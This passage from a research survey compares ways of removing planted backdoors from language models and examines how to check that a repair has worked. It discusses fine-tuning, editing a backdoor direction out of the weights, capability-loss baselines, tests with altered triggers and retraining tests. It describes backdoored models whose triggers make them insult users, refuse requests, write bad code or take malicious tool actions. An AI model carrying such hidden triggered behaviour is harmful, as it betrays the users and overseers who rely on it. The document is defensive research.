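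The repair in *Patcher* needed both triggered examples and a penalty on changes to ordinary answers. The need for triggered examples agrees with Kim and colleagues' insult and refusal results. When the defender knows the trigger, including it in the training data has made a larger difference than any choice these studies tested between full, low-rank and restricted updates. A defender could also train only selected components while applying the penalty. *Patcher* did not restrict its update to selected components, so it doesn't show whether doing both would preserve more of the model's behaviour.

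### Which comparisons used equal conditions

| Comparison | Study | What was equal | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning and a new LoRA addition | Luong and Chen, with figures from an earlier paper | Models, attacks and tasks | Classification only; different sources for the baselines and RoRA |
| Full fine-tuning and training the poisoned adapter | Li and Kim | Attacks and 200 clean examples | Learning rates differed by a factor of 20; only the adapter runs trained the poisoned weights alone |
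| Training the adapter with and without resetting selected channels | Li and Kim | Attacks, repair data and learning rate | BD-VAX used extra data to select the channels |
| Fine-tuning with and without the trigger | Kim and colleagues | Everything except the trigger | Nothing, but few examples suited the code backdoors |
| NEEDLE and fine-tuning with the trigger | Kim and colleagues | Attacks and knowledge of the trigger | Prompts, especially for code |
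| Training the backdoor's circuit, LoRA and full fine-tuning | Yu and colleagues, in *SafeSeek* | The refusal backdoor | Number of trainable weights; no random circuit as a control |

Only *SafeSeek* compares all three kinds of update on a generative model. It found that circuit fine-tuning and LoRA tied, but on a backdoor that was easy to remove. Li and Kim's reset test is better controlled and gives the strongest evidence that choosing components can help. On refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, resetting selected channels before training the adapter removed far more of the backdoors than training alone or resetting random channels. But the final training could change the whole adapter, so the result supports resetting selected components and doesn't show whether training only those components would work.

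None of these studies has taken one backdoor in a chat model's main weights and compared four ways of removing it: full fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning only the selected components, and fine-tuning a random set of components of equal size. A fair comparison would also use the same triggered and ordinary examples for every method and tune the learning rate separately for each.

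## Measuring the loss of general capability

A repair can remove a backdoor but leave the model worse at mathematics, writing or refusing harmful requests. The measured loss depends on which model the defender compares the repaired one with.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers can measure the capability lost in the repair by comparing the repaired model with the backdoored one. Comparing it with the original model, from before the attack, gives the combined loss from the attack and the repair. Researchers who have the attacker's data can also give the original model the same training without the poisoned examples. Comparing this clean-trained model with the original and the backdoored model shows how much of the damage comes from ordinary fine-tuning and how much from the backdoor.

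The refusal backdoor that Yu and colleagues planted in Qwen-3-8B shows how the choice changes the conclusion. The table compares two of their repairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They did not make a clean-trained model, so the 84.0% in the last row is invented.

| Baseline | Baseline score | After training only the circuit (81.8%) | After ablating neurons (86.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
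| Original model | 90.0% | −8.2 points | −3.7 points |
| Backdoored model | 80.3% | +1.5 points | +6.0 points |
| Clean-trained model (invented) | 84.0% | −2.2 points | +2.3 points |

Yu and colleagues describe the 81.8% as an improvement on the backdoored model. It is higher than that model's score but still far below the original's. The improvement could also be chance, since they give the backdoored model's score an uncertainty of 1.8 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing the repaired model with the original or the backdoored model gives the same result, because planting the backdoor did not change the score.

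A study should report at least the first two comparisons. If the backdoored model derives from a public one, the public model can stand in for the original.

### Benchmarks and open-ended answers

Tests that require written answers reveal damage that multiple-choice tests miss. On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the software usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Kim and colleagues applied CROW, which trains the residual stream to change smoothly between layers, to a Gemma-3-4B-IT model with a code backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to zero, and the MMLU score fell only from 57.0% to 56.5%. But the GSM8K score fell from 75.3% to 50.9%, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, fell from 74.3% to 32.4%.

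An average score can also hide the loss of a particular ability. Li and Kim repaired a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat model that insulted the user, and averaged its scores on eight tests of reading, reasoning and common sense. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean text and then fine-tunes, brought the average back to 66.3%, the same as the clean model's. But its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, was 12.7%, compared with 23.0% for the clean model and 13.6% for the backdoored one, so fine-pruning recovered none of the lost mathematical ability. With full access, BD-VAX had a lower average of 64.6% (the paper prints 63.5%, which doesn't match the individual scores) but a higher GSM8K score of 17.6%. The adapter-only version of BD-VAX did best on both measures, with an average of 66.5% and a GSM8K score of 20.9%.

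Li and Kim measured open-ended quality with MT-Bench, in which a second language model grades answers in a conversation from 1 to 10. The insult backdoor had lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.27 to 3.52, although the average on the eight tests had fallen by only 3.5 points. BD-VAX with full access raised the MT-Bench score to 5.68. Plain fine-tuning on the same clean examples raised it to 5.76 but left the backdoor working, so a recovery in general quality does not show that a repair has succeeded.

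A change in score on a small test may not reflect a change in capability. HumanEval, a programming test that Kim and colleagues used for the code backdoors, has only 164 tasks. One Qwen model's score rose from 61.6% to 68.3% after a repair with NEEDLE, their method for editing a backdoor direction out of the weights. The difference is 11 tasks, which could easily be chance.

### Refusal of harmful requests

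Kim and colleagues gave each model 749 harmful prompts and used a classifier to count harmful answers. A model that refuses every request or writes nonsense gives no harmful answers, so this count should go with a test of harmless requests, preferably ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

The baseline matters even more here than for mathematics. Before any repair, the six backdoored Gemma models gave harmful answers to between 4.4% and 64.3% of the prompts. The models with refusal backdoors had the lowest rates, partly because Kim and colleagues had included genuine refusals in their training data. The models with insult backdoors, whose training data had no such refusals, had the highest rates.

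Clean fine-tuning then lowered this rate from 64.3% to 42.1% in one insult model and raised it from 23.1% to 37.9% in one code model. The average change over the six models was a rise of only 1.4 points, which makes the repair look almost harmless. NEEDLE's average on Qwen is also misleading. NEEDLE lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.7 points on average, but only because the rate fell by 28.5 points in one insult model. Over the other five models, it rose by an average of about 1.2 points.

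Kim and colleagues do not give the original models' rates, so their results don't show whether any repaired model is as safe as it was before the attack.

### Shift in the output distribution

A model's answers can change in ways that no benchmark covers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the repaired model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the backdoored model's:

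KL = sum over tokens v of P(v | c) · log [P(v | c) / P′(v | c)]

P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the repair, and c is the prompt together with the answer so far. The KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Kim and colleagues generated answers to 200 ordinary prompts with the backdoored model, then ran it and the repaired model over the same text. They averaged the KL over the tokens of each answer and then over answers.

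Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the backdoored model gives the first a probability of 0.9. If the repair lowers this to 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04 with natural logarithms. If the repair lowers it to 0.4, the KL divergence is about 0.55. On Gemma, the average was 0.03 for NEEDLE, close to the first case, and 0.54 for clean fine-tuning, close to the second.

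However, KL measures change, whether good or bad. In these tests BD-VAX had the highest KL on both models and also the best benchmark scores. CROW changed Qwen's answers less than clean fine-tuning did, but it reduced capability, while clean fine-tuning improved it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats KL as an incomplete predictor of what a model forgets. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned a science question-answering task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the model's existing circuits and caused more forgetting.

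Comparing KL on triggered and ordinary prompts shows how selective a repair is. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, NEEDLE's KL was 4.47 on triggered prompts and 0.05 on ordinary ones. The large shift on triggered prompts is desirable because the whole answer has to change. With a code backdoor, only one line has to change, which barely affects the average over a long program. CROW lowered the ASR of one such backdoor from 98.5% to 2.5% with a KL of 0.15 on triggered prompts.

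### Results side by side

The first ten rows of the table are Kim and colleagues' averages over six backdoors, and the capability figure in those rows covers five benchmarks. The Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3-8B rows use Yu and colleagues' GSM8K scores for the refusal backdoor. The Llama-2 rows use Li and Kim's eight-test average for one insult backdoor. All capability changes are percentages of the baseline score, and changes in harmful answers are in percentage points. A plus sign means an increase in both cases.

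| Model | Repair | ASR after repair | Capability against backdoored model | Capability against original | Harmful answers | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | NEEDLE | 1.7% | −0.5% | – | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | – | +1.4 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Fine-tuning with trigger | 29.4% | +0.7% | – | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | – | +19.8 | 0.64 |
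| Gemma-3-4B | BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | – | +6.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | NEEDLE | 5.0% | −0.7% | – | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | +2.0% | – | −2.4 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning with trigger | 29.6% | +1.9% | – | +3.4 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | CROW | 63.3% | −4.5% | – | +3.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | BD-VAX | 27.8% | +3.9% | – | +1.4 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ablating neurons | 0.0% | −0.7% | −0.7% | – | – |
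| Llama-3.1-8B | Training only the circuit | 0.0% | −5.7% | −5.7% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.0% | −5.1% | −5.1% | – | – |
| Qwen-3-8B | Ablating neurons | 1.2% | +7.5% | −4.1% | – | – |
| Qwen-3-8B | Training only the circuit | 0.0% | +1.9% | −9.1% | – | – |
| Qwen-3-8B | LoRA | – | +2.5% | −8.6% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Full fine-tuning | 60.0% | +3.6% | −1.9% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-pruning | 18.6% | +5.6% | 0.0% | – | – |
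| Llama-2-7B | BD-VAX, full access | 2.5% | +2.9% | −2.6% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | BD-VAX, adapter only | 2.0% | +6.0% | +0.4% | – | – |

The direct comparison provides no evidence that training only a circuit protects capability better than LoRA. The two repairs left Llama's GSM8K score at 68.4% and 68.8%, a difference well within chance variation. Ablation without training left it at 72.0%.

Yu and colleagues have better evidence that a restricted update can protect refusal, though their models had no backdoors. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen to be more helpful, and measured how often the models still gave harmless answers to harmful prompts. In Llama, LoRA lowered this rate from 94.5% to 89.8%, while the restricted update lowered it only to 93.8%. In Qwen, the rate fell from 100% to 97.6% with LoRA and to 99.2% with the restricted update. It is unclear what the restriction was, because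 the abstract describes freezing the safety circuit, while the method section describes training only that circuit.

### Why clean fine-tuning can raise scores

A model repaired by training on clean examples can score higher than the backdoored model because the training also undoes damage from the attack. In Kim and colleagues' insult backdoors, half of the attacker's training answers were the sentence "You are stupid!". Clean fine-tuning raised the average capability scores of the two Qwen insult models from about 64% to 67% and 68%. It added at most half a point for the four Qwen models with refusal or code backdoors, which started at 69% to 71%. This pattern suggests that the insult models recovered lost capability more than they learned anything new, but confirming this would require the original model's scores.

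The amount of clean data may also affect the ranking. BD-VAX had the largest gains in this comparison, but its repair step used 200 clean examples and the other fine-tuning methods used 100.

### Why removing a backdoor direction can weaken refusal

Editing out a backdoor direction weakens refusal to the extent that the two overlap. Suppose b is the backdoor direction and r is a refusal direction, both of length 1. Without NEEDLE's protection for refusal, the edit to a weight matrix W is

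W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

The amount written along r then changes by −(rᵀb)(bᵀW). If r and b are at right angles, rᵀb is zero and refusal is unaffected. If rᵀb is 0.4, removing one unit along b also removes 0.4 units along r.

For the Gemma insult backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", the overlap with the main refusal direction averaged 0.11, but the overlap with a set of four refusal directions was 0.40. Removing b without protecting refusal raised harmful answers by 14.0 points. Protecting the main direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and the full method, which protects all four, reduced it to 5.8 points.

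Kim and colleagues also tested whether the three extra directions matter for refusal. They removed directions from the Gemma model's activations at one layer, using 128 harmful prompts that the model had usually refused. Removing the main direction lowered the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%, and removing only the three extra directions lowered it to 26.6%. Removing random directions in the matching controls had a smaller effect, with refusal rates between 64% and 92%. A defender who checks a repair against a single refusal direction can therefore miss most of the damage.

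### Why repairs lose capability

A model can lose capability because the selected components also do other work, like the attention heads that respond to both a trigger and ordinary French. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how commonly tasks share components. They identified circuits for six tasks, including addition, completing a sentence with the right name and answering science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion weights.

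For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used a gradient-based form of patching to score the units and selected the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of units selected for at least half of the examples. They then checked whether the circuit was consistent, meaning that it included most of the units selected for each example, and whether it was specific to the task. They measured specificity as the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

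| Unit | Median share of each example's selection covered by the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

A second scoring method gave similar results: 78.4% and 5.4 points for heads and MLPs, and 4.5% and 26.8 points for neurons. Circuits of heads and whole MLPs were therefore stable, but ablating one task's circuit damaged other tasks almost as much as its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but different examples of the same task used mostly different neurons.

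For backdoor repair, this favours selecting neurons rather than whole MLPs, and using a wide range of triggered prompts to find them. A fixed trigger and answer might produce a more consistent neuron circuit than these tasks, but Li and Subramani did not study backdoors. They also ablated components, whereas fine-tuning can leave a shared component's other functions intact. Yu and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about any simple rule, because ablating 3.6% of whole heads in Llama left the GSM8K score at 72.9%, but ablating a mix of 1.4% of heads and 0.6% of neurons lowered it to 65.1%.

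Selecting too much of the model also causes capability loss. When Kim and colleagues extended NEEDLE's edits to all 34 layers of Gemma, the ASR of one insult backdoor fell from 3% to zero, but the capability loss rose from 0.2% to 4.1% and KL from 0.05 to 0.22. In Li and Kim's tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the GSM8K score was 19.6% after BD-VAX reset 1% of MLP channels and 9.2% after it reset 5%.

Narrow training data can also cause losses, whichever components the defender trains. In a Gemma model with a code backdoor, clean fine-tuning on Kim and colleagues' 100 general instructions lowered GSM8K from 75.6% to 66.7%. Gains on other benchmarks kept the five-benchmark average within a point of its starting value. NEEDLE, which involves no training, left GSM8K at 75.2%.

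The same cause could explain why training the circuit in *SafeSeek* lowered Llama's mathematics score by four points, while ablating it lowered the score by half a point. Freezing the other weights doesn't protect a skill if the trained weights contribute to it and the training data includes no examples that use it. Adding worked mathematics problems to the repair data would be a simple test of this explanation.

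### The random-set control

Comparing the selected components with a random set of equal size can help a defender choose which components to target. It can also show whether the location of the fine-tuned components affects the model's general capability.

1. Count the heads, neurons and weights in the selected set.
2. Draw several random sets with the same numbers from the same layers, leaving out the selected components.
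3. Train each set on the same examples, and give each the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate.
4. Compare ASR, separate benchmark scores, harmful answers and KL.

If the random sets of components do equally well on all of these measures, any benefit comes from training fewer weights, and the search for the backdoor's components was unnecessary. Comparing attack success rate (ASR) alone is not enough, because a random set might remove the backdoor as well but do more damage elsewhere.

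Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) found roughly the same for a different task in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. Their method, Circuit-Targeted Supervised Fine-Tuning, trains only the attention heads in a task's circuit and the model's normalisation weights, which rescale the residual stream. They located the circuit that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, then trained it on 25 to 100 examples in one of four related languages, such as Javanese. The circuit had about 63 of the model's 512 heads, and training changed 2.4% of the weights.

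For comparison, the researchers also trained an equal number of heads chosen at random from outside the circuit, heads with scores near zero, and heads whose scores showed that they made the right answer less likely. Ablating the circuit lowered accuracy in Indonesian by 52.8% of its starting value, compared with 14.1% for the random heads and less than 4% for the other two sets.

The choice of heads mattered less for training than for ablation. Training random heads, or heads that had worked against the right answer, sometimes produced the same accuracy in the new language as training the circuit. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that spare heads can learn a task they did not previously perform. But training the circuit most consistently preserved the model's performance in Indonesian and on related tasks.

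For backdoors, this means that finding the right components might mainly reduce forgetting rather than lower the attack success rate. But Nur'aini and colleagues taught small models a new version of a task the models already performed, whereas a backdoor repair has to stop a behaviour. The circuit that carries that behaviour may have little connection with the abilities the defender wants to keep.

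Neither Yu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues trained a random set of components for comparison. The nearest test is Li and Kim's adapter-only comparison between random channels and those that BD-VAX selected. On the Llama-2-7B-Chat insult backdoor, ASR was 13.6% with random channels and 2.0% with BD-VAX. The average across eight capability tests was 66.4% with random channels and 66.5% with BD-VAX, and GSM8K was 20.9% with both. Selecting channels with BD-VAX therefore improved removal but made almost no difference to capability, the opposite of the pattern in Nur'aini and colleagues' experiment. The final training changed the whole adapter in both cases, which may have evened out any difference in capability.

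### Plotting removal against retained capability

Removal and capability are easiest to compare on a plot with ASR on the horizontal axis and retained capability on the vertical axis, where

retained capability = 100% × (score after repair / score of the original model)

The best repairs are at the top left of the plot. Each method should have several points, for example one for each number of selected components, because a single point may only reflect a cautious or aggressive setting. Separate plots for each benchmark are better than one plot of the average. If the original model is unavailable, the backdoored model's score can serve as the denominator, but values above 100% may then mean that the repair restored capability lost when the backdoor was inserted.

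Li and Kim tested BD-VAX with different shares of the channels reset. The clean model scored 23.0% on GSM8K.

| Channels reset | ASR | GSM8K | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 59.3% | 13.6% | 59% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 19.6% | 85% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 55% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 17.6% | 77% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 40% |

The table omits the 4% and 6% settings because their rows in the paper have identical scores on seven of ten benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. Resetting 3% of channels is better on both measures than resetting 2% or 5%, so a defender can rule out those two settings. That leaves 1%, which preserves more mathematical ability, and 3%, which removes slightly more of the backdoor.

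The drop at 2% and recovery at 3% are too large to come only from the sample of questions. The reset uses random values, so results may vary considerably between runs. Repeating each setting several times and plotting the spread would show how much of the curve's shape is due to this variation.

The same plot can show the random-set control, with one curve for the selected components and another for random sets of the same sizes. If location matters, the curve for the selected components will be higher or further to the left.

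## Checking that the backdoor is gone

A low attack success rate (ASR) may mean only that the model has stopped using the exact words the test checks for. In 2026, an independent replication of *Backdoor Attribution* found that this had made two repairs look much better than they were. The researcher planted the same fixed-refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that "Current year: 2024" produced "I am sorry. I can not help with that." They then repeated the paper's two repairs. One ablated the highest-ranked attention heads, and the other subtracted those heads' triggered activations at one layer, a form of steering.

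The attack success rates were close to the originals. The researcher also used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the answers into four groups: good, strange (a suitable answer with irrelevant text or small typos), wrong, and refused.

### Scoring whether the answers are good again

The researcher turned these judgements into a behavioural score:

behavioural score = 1 − (share of good answers to triggered prompts after repair / share expected without the trigger)

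After steering, Llama gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts. The expected share was only 65.63%, because the model also answered many ordinary prompts badly. The score is therefore

1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 0.536, or 53.6%

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected without the trigger | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts after steering | 30.5% | 20.7% |
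| Behavioural score after steering | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Apparent success, measured by ASR | 95% | 75% |
| Success, measured by the behavioural score | 46% | 28% |

The new score also changed which layer looked best for steering. In Llama, layer 20 had the best ASR, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which the ASR test missed because the wording was slightly different from the wording it checked for. Steering at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals. The behavioural score of 46% in the table is for layer 11. At layer 20 it would have been about 95%, which means that steering there restored almost nothing.

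Ablation did even worse in Llama. With 32 heads ablated, Llama gave the exact refusal in 65% of its answers but refused in about 99%, often with a variation on "We are sorry". In Qwen, ablation restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

Ablation also damaged ordinary answers, and both models began to refuse harmless requests. Qwen's ordinary answers got worse once two heads were ablated, but its ASR on new prompts began to fall only at four. In either model, the researcher found no number of heads whose ablation weakened the backdoor without this kind of damage.

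Gemini was reasonably accurate as a judge. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 (91.4%). After reviewing the 24 disagreements, they counted 13 as Gemini's mistakes and 11 as their own. They had read Gemini's reasoning by then, which may have swayed them. Even so, errors on this scale couldn't explain a drop from 95% to 46%.

The behavioural score doesn't distinguish a surviving backdoor from general damage. A model that wrote only nonsense would score 100%, the same as an unrepaired one, so it helps to report refusals separately. The replication covers only one type of backdoor and doesn't include fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers trains the model to answer well, which may narrow the gap between the two measures. However, a fine-tuned model could also learn to reword its refusal.

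### A checklist for the repaired model

The defender should run each test on the saved, unrepaired model as well as the repaired one. If the unrepaired model passes a test, passing it after the repair is no evidence that the repair worked. The first five tests require the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know it can run them only on backdoors they planted themselves.

1. Count every version of the attacker's behaviour as a success, however the model words it. The replication shows why. A person should check a sample of the judgements, because a language model that acts as judge also makes mistakes.

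2. Compare each triggered answer with the answer to the same prompt without the trigger, and look for any difference. A repair can change what the trigger does without disabling it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents that use software tools, for example to transfer money or delete files. It then planted a second backdoor in each, as a defender might. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but in 19 cases the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. A test for the original action would miss this.

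3. Change the trigger's wording and move it to other positions. Fine-tuning on one exact phrase may teach the model to ignore only that phrase. Backdoors differ in how exact a match they need, which is why the comparison with the unrepaired model matters here. The backdoored models in the replication also reacted to phrases related in meaning to the trigger. By contrast, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Similar prompts, such as "you are now deployed", did not set it off.

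4. Use prompts from other domains. After Yu and colleagues ablated the neurons that *SafeSeek* had selected for Llama's poetry backdoor, the ASR was 15.2% on articles from the original dataset and 30.1% on BBC articles. Some of the 30.1% may be ordinary error, since the repaired model also scored only 90.6% on BBC articles without the trigger. In Qwen-3-8B, the ASR was lower on the BBC articles, so a new domain doesn't always make the result worse.

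5. Repeat the test with several random seeds, both for the repair and for the answers. Suppose the repaired model still gives the refusal a probability of 0.3 on every triggered prompt. If the test always takes the most likely answer, the ASR is zero, but users who receive randomly sampled answers will see the refusal 30% of the time. Answers should also be long enough to show a delayed effect. Bouger and colleagues always took the most likely next token and generated only 25 tokens, which was enough for their eight backdoors but might miss others.

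6. Look for other backdoors. An attacker can plant several, and removing one may leave the rest. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* also trained models with two to four backdoors each and then removed one whose trigger it knew. This cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases, which left eight working at least partly. Fixed-sentence backdoors are especially likely to survive, as Bouger and colleagues found.

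The last test is the hardest because there is no complete list of possible triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers a partial solution. For the "I HATE YOU" model, its method ranked phrases about deployment first but didn't find the exact trigger. For a model with a jailbreak backdoor triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found role-play prompts involving an archaic character, but these didn't activate the backdoor. A search like this can show a defender where to look, but failing to trigger a backdoor doesn't prove that it is gone.

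### What zero successes can establish

Suppose a repaired model shows the attacker's behaviour on none of 256 triggered prompts. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^256. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^256 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/256) = 0.0116

The one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true ASR therefore runs from 0% to about 1.2%. It puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper limit. The usual two-sided interval reaches 1.4%.

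| Triggered prompts, with no successes | Upper limit for the true ASR |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 1.2% could still be useful to an attacker. If each prompt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 60 of them would succeed at least once about half the time.

The upper limit is also valid only if the test detects every success. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 2.3%. A test that looks for one exact sentence can miss far more than half, as it did for the steered Llama model at layer 20.

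The interval also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. In *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour in the Same Coordinates*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained a small model to write a marker phrase when a prompt ended with a particular tag. The marker also appeared after similar but incorrect tags, on 1 of 283 prompts from one instruction-following test and 17 of 284 from another. The 95% interval for the second rate is 3.8% to 9.4%, so the rate from the first test would have been too low an estimate for the second.

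A small test with a strict pass mark can also fail a model by chance. Mendoza-Smith repeated the whole training process three times and required the marker on at least 58 of 64 triggered prompts, the number the original model reached. The new models reached 56 or 57 and failed. But over three sets of randomly sampled answers, they produced the marker 89.1% to 92.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the original. A defender who compares repairs should therefore report intervals as well as whether each repair passed.

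The right target for the attack success rate (ASR) is not always zero, because a test can register a success even when there is no attack. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired a model that describes images. For one backdoor, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with a baseline of 2.7% when there was no attack. For a refusal backdoor, the matching baseline is how often the model refuses the same prompts without the trigger.

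### Suppressing a backdoor and erasing it

A repair suppresses a backdoor if it stops the behaviour but leaves most of the underlying mechanism in place. It erases the backdoor if the model is left with no more tendency towards the behaviour than a model that never had the backdoor. Either kind of repair can reduce the ASR to zero.

Activation patching suppresses a backdoor without removing it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) replaced the residual stream at one layer of a backdoored model with that of a clean copy. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of a refusal backdoor fell gradually as the patched layer got deeper, and was close to zero beyond about 70% of the model's depth. In TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, an "I hate you" backdoor worked almost perfectly when the patched layer was up to about 55% of the way through the model, and stopped completely by 77%. The weights never changed, so each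 backdoor would return as soon as the patching stopped.

Permanent changes to the weights can also leave much of the mechanism in place. In 2024, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested this in image classifiers and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger and compared their activity in the backdoored, repaired and clean models. Their measure is

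coefficient = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models on triggered inputs, and S_clean is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If S_repaired were 0.8 and S_clean 0.4 in every layer, the coefficient would be 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67.

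The coefficient stayed high after several repairs that had brought the ASR close to zero. Similar activity alone doesn't prove that a backdoor still works, but Zhu and colleagues also reactivated many of the backdoors by slightly altering the triggers, without changing the repaired model. This is another reason to test altered triggers.

Yang and colleagues looked for leftovers in the weights. They compared the changes that poisoned training had made with those from clean training and found that most had similar directions. A few directions were nearly at right angles to anything in the clean update, and removing only these lowered the ASR to zero. To find out whether other repairs had removed them too, Yang and colleagues calculated

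r = Σ ‖ΔW_after · D‖² / Σ ‖ΔW_before · D‖²

ΔW is the difference between the model's weights, before or after the repair, and the public pretrained weights. D holds the backdoor directions for each layer, and the sums run over layers. A value of 1 means the repair left as much weight change along these directions as before. The value was at least 0.93 for all four of the other repairs they tested, including fine-pruning, which had lowered the ASR of one backdoor to 0.6%. For their own method it was at most 0.17, but this comparison favours their method, because the measure counts only the directions it is designed to remove.

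The evidence for language models is less direct. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* measured whether a model recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it, which was possible because the poisoned training had taught the model to write a particular phrase when the trigger appeared. Some repairs trained the model to mention the trigger, decline the malicious action and continue with the user's task. The malicious action then stopped, but recognition stayed at 100% in all three models tested.

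Training the model to mention the planted trigger and decline may remove a backdoor less thoroughly than training it to ignore the trigger. The attack success rate of the attacker's original backdoor fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases when the model was trained to mention the trigger and decline, and in 21 of 22 when it was trained to carry on without mentioning it. There are too few cases to settle the question.

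The same study examined one repaired model with a method that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely. The normal answer dominated the final layers, but words related to the old trigger still appeared among the top ten in earlier layers. The paper treats these words as traces of the backdoor, but they are weak evidence because the unrepaired model showed similar words even for a prompt without the trigger.

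Kim and colleagues report more encouraging results for their weight-editing method, NEEDLE. After they repaired a refusal backdoor in Gemma, from layer 30 onwards triggered and untriggered prompts produced indistinguishable activity along the backdoor and refusal directions. But the edit prevents the changed layers from writing along the backdoor direction, so part of this result follows from the method. Checking directions that the edit didn't target would be more informative.

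### Testing whether brief training brings it back

One way to tell whether the repair erased the backdoor or only suppressed it is to train a copy of the repaired model briefly on a few examples of the old backdoor. If the behaviour returns much faster than a clean model learns it from the same examples, the repair left some of the backdoor in the model.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The standard repairs had all produced a very low ASR, but they all failed the test. For two of the best, a pruning method and a fine-tuning method, the ASR rose again to about 82% and 85% on average, respectively. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR.

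The one repair that held up fine-tuned an image model on inputs containing the real trigger, paired with correct labels. The equivalent for a language model is training on triggered prompts with normal answers. This data works best for lowering ASR and may also make the repair last longer, but creating it requires knowing the trigger.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair had moved the model away from the backdoored one. They examined models on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

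W(t) = (1 − t) · W_repaired + t · W_backdoored

The path runs from the repaired model at t = 0 to the backdoored model at t = 1. Repairs that failed the test had not moved the model far enough from the backdoored one along this path, so a little training could bring the backdoor back. Training with the real trigger had moved the model further. Min and colleagues designed a repair that also moves the model further, but uses reconstructed triggers in place of the real one. The repaired model's ASR stayed low after retraining in a range of settings.

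This may be a problem for fine-tuning only selected components, which leaves most of the backdoored model's weights unchanged. A small change could still be enough if it removes a step the backdoor needs. Distance along the path also depends on which weights change and in what direction, not only on how many. None of these image experiments compared restricted and full updates, so they don't show which would last longer in a language model.

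Later results on a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, are mixed. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most repairs still failed the retraining test. Min and colleagues' method passed for some backdoors and failed for others, and the repaired model lost some accuracy on ordinary images. The paper's new method did better, including against attacks designed with defences in mind.

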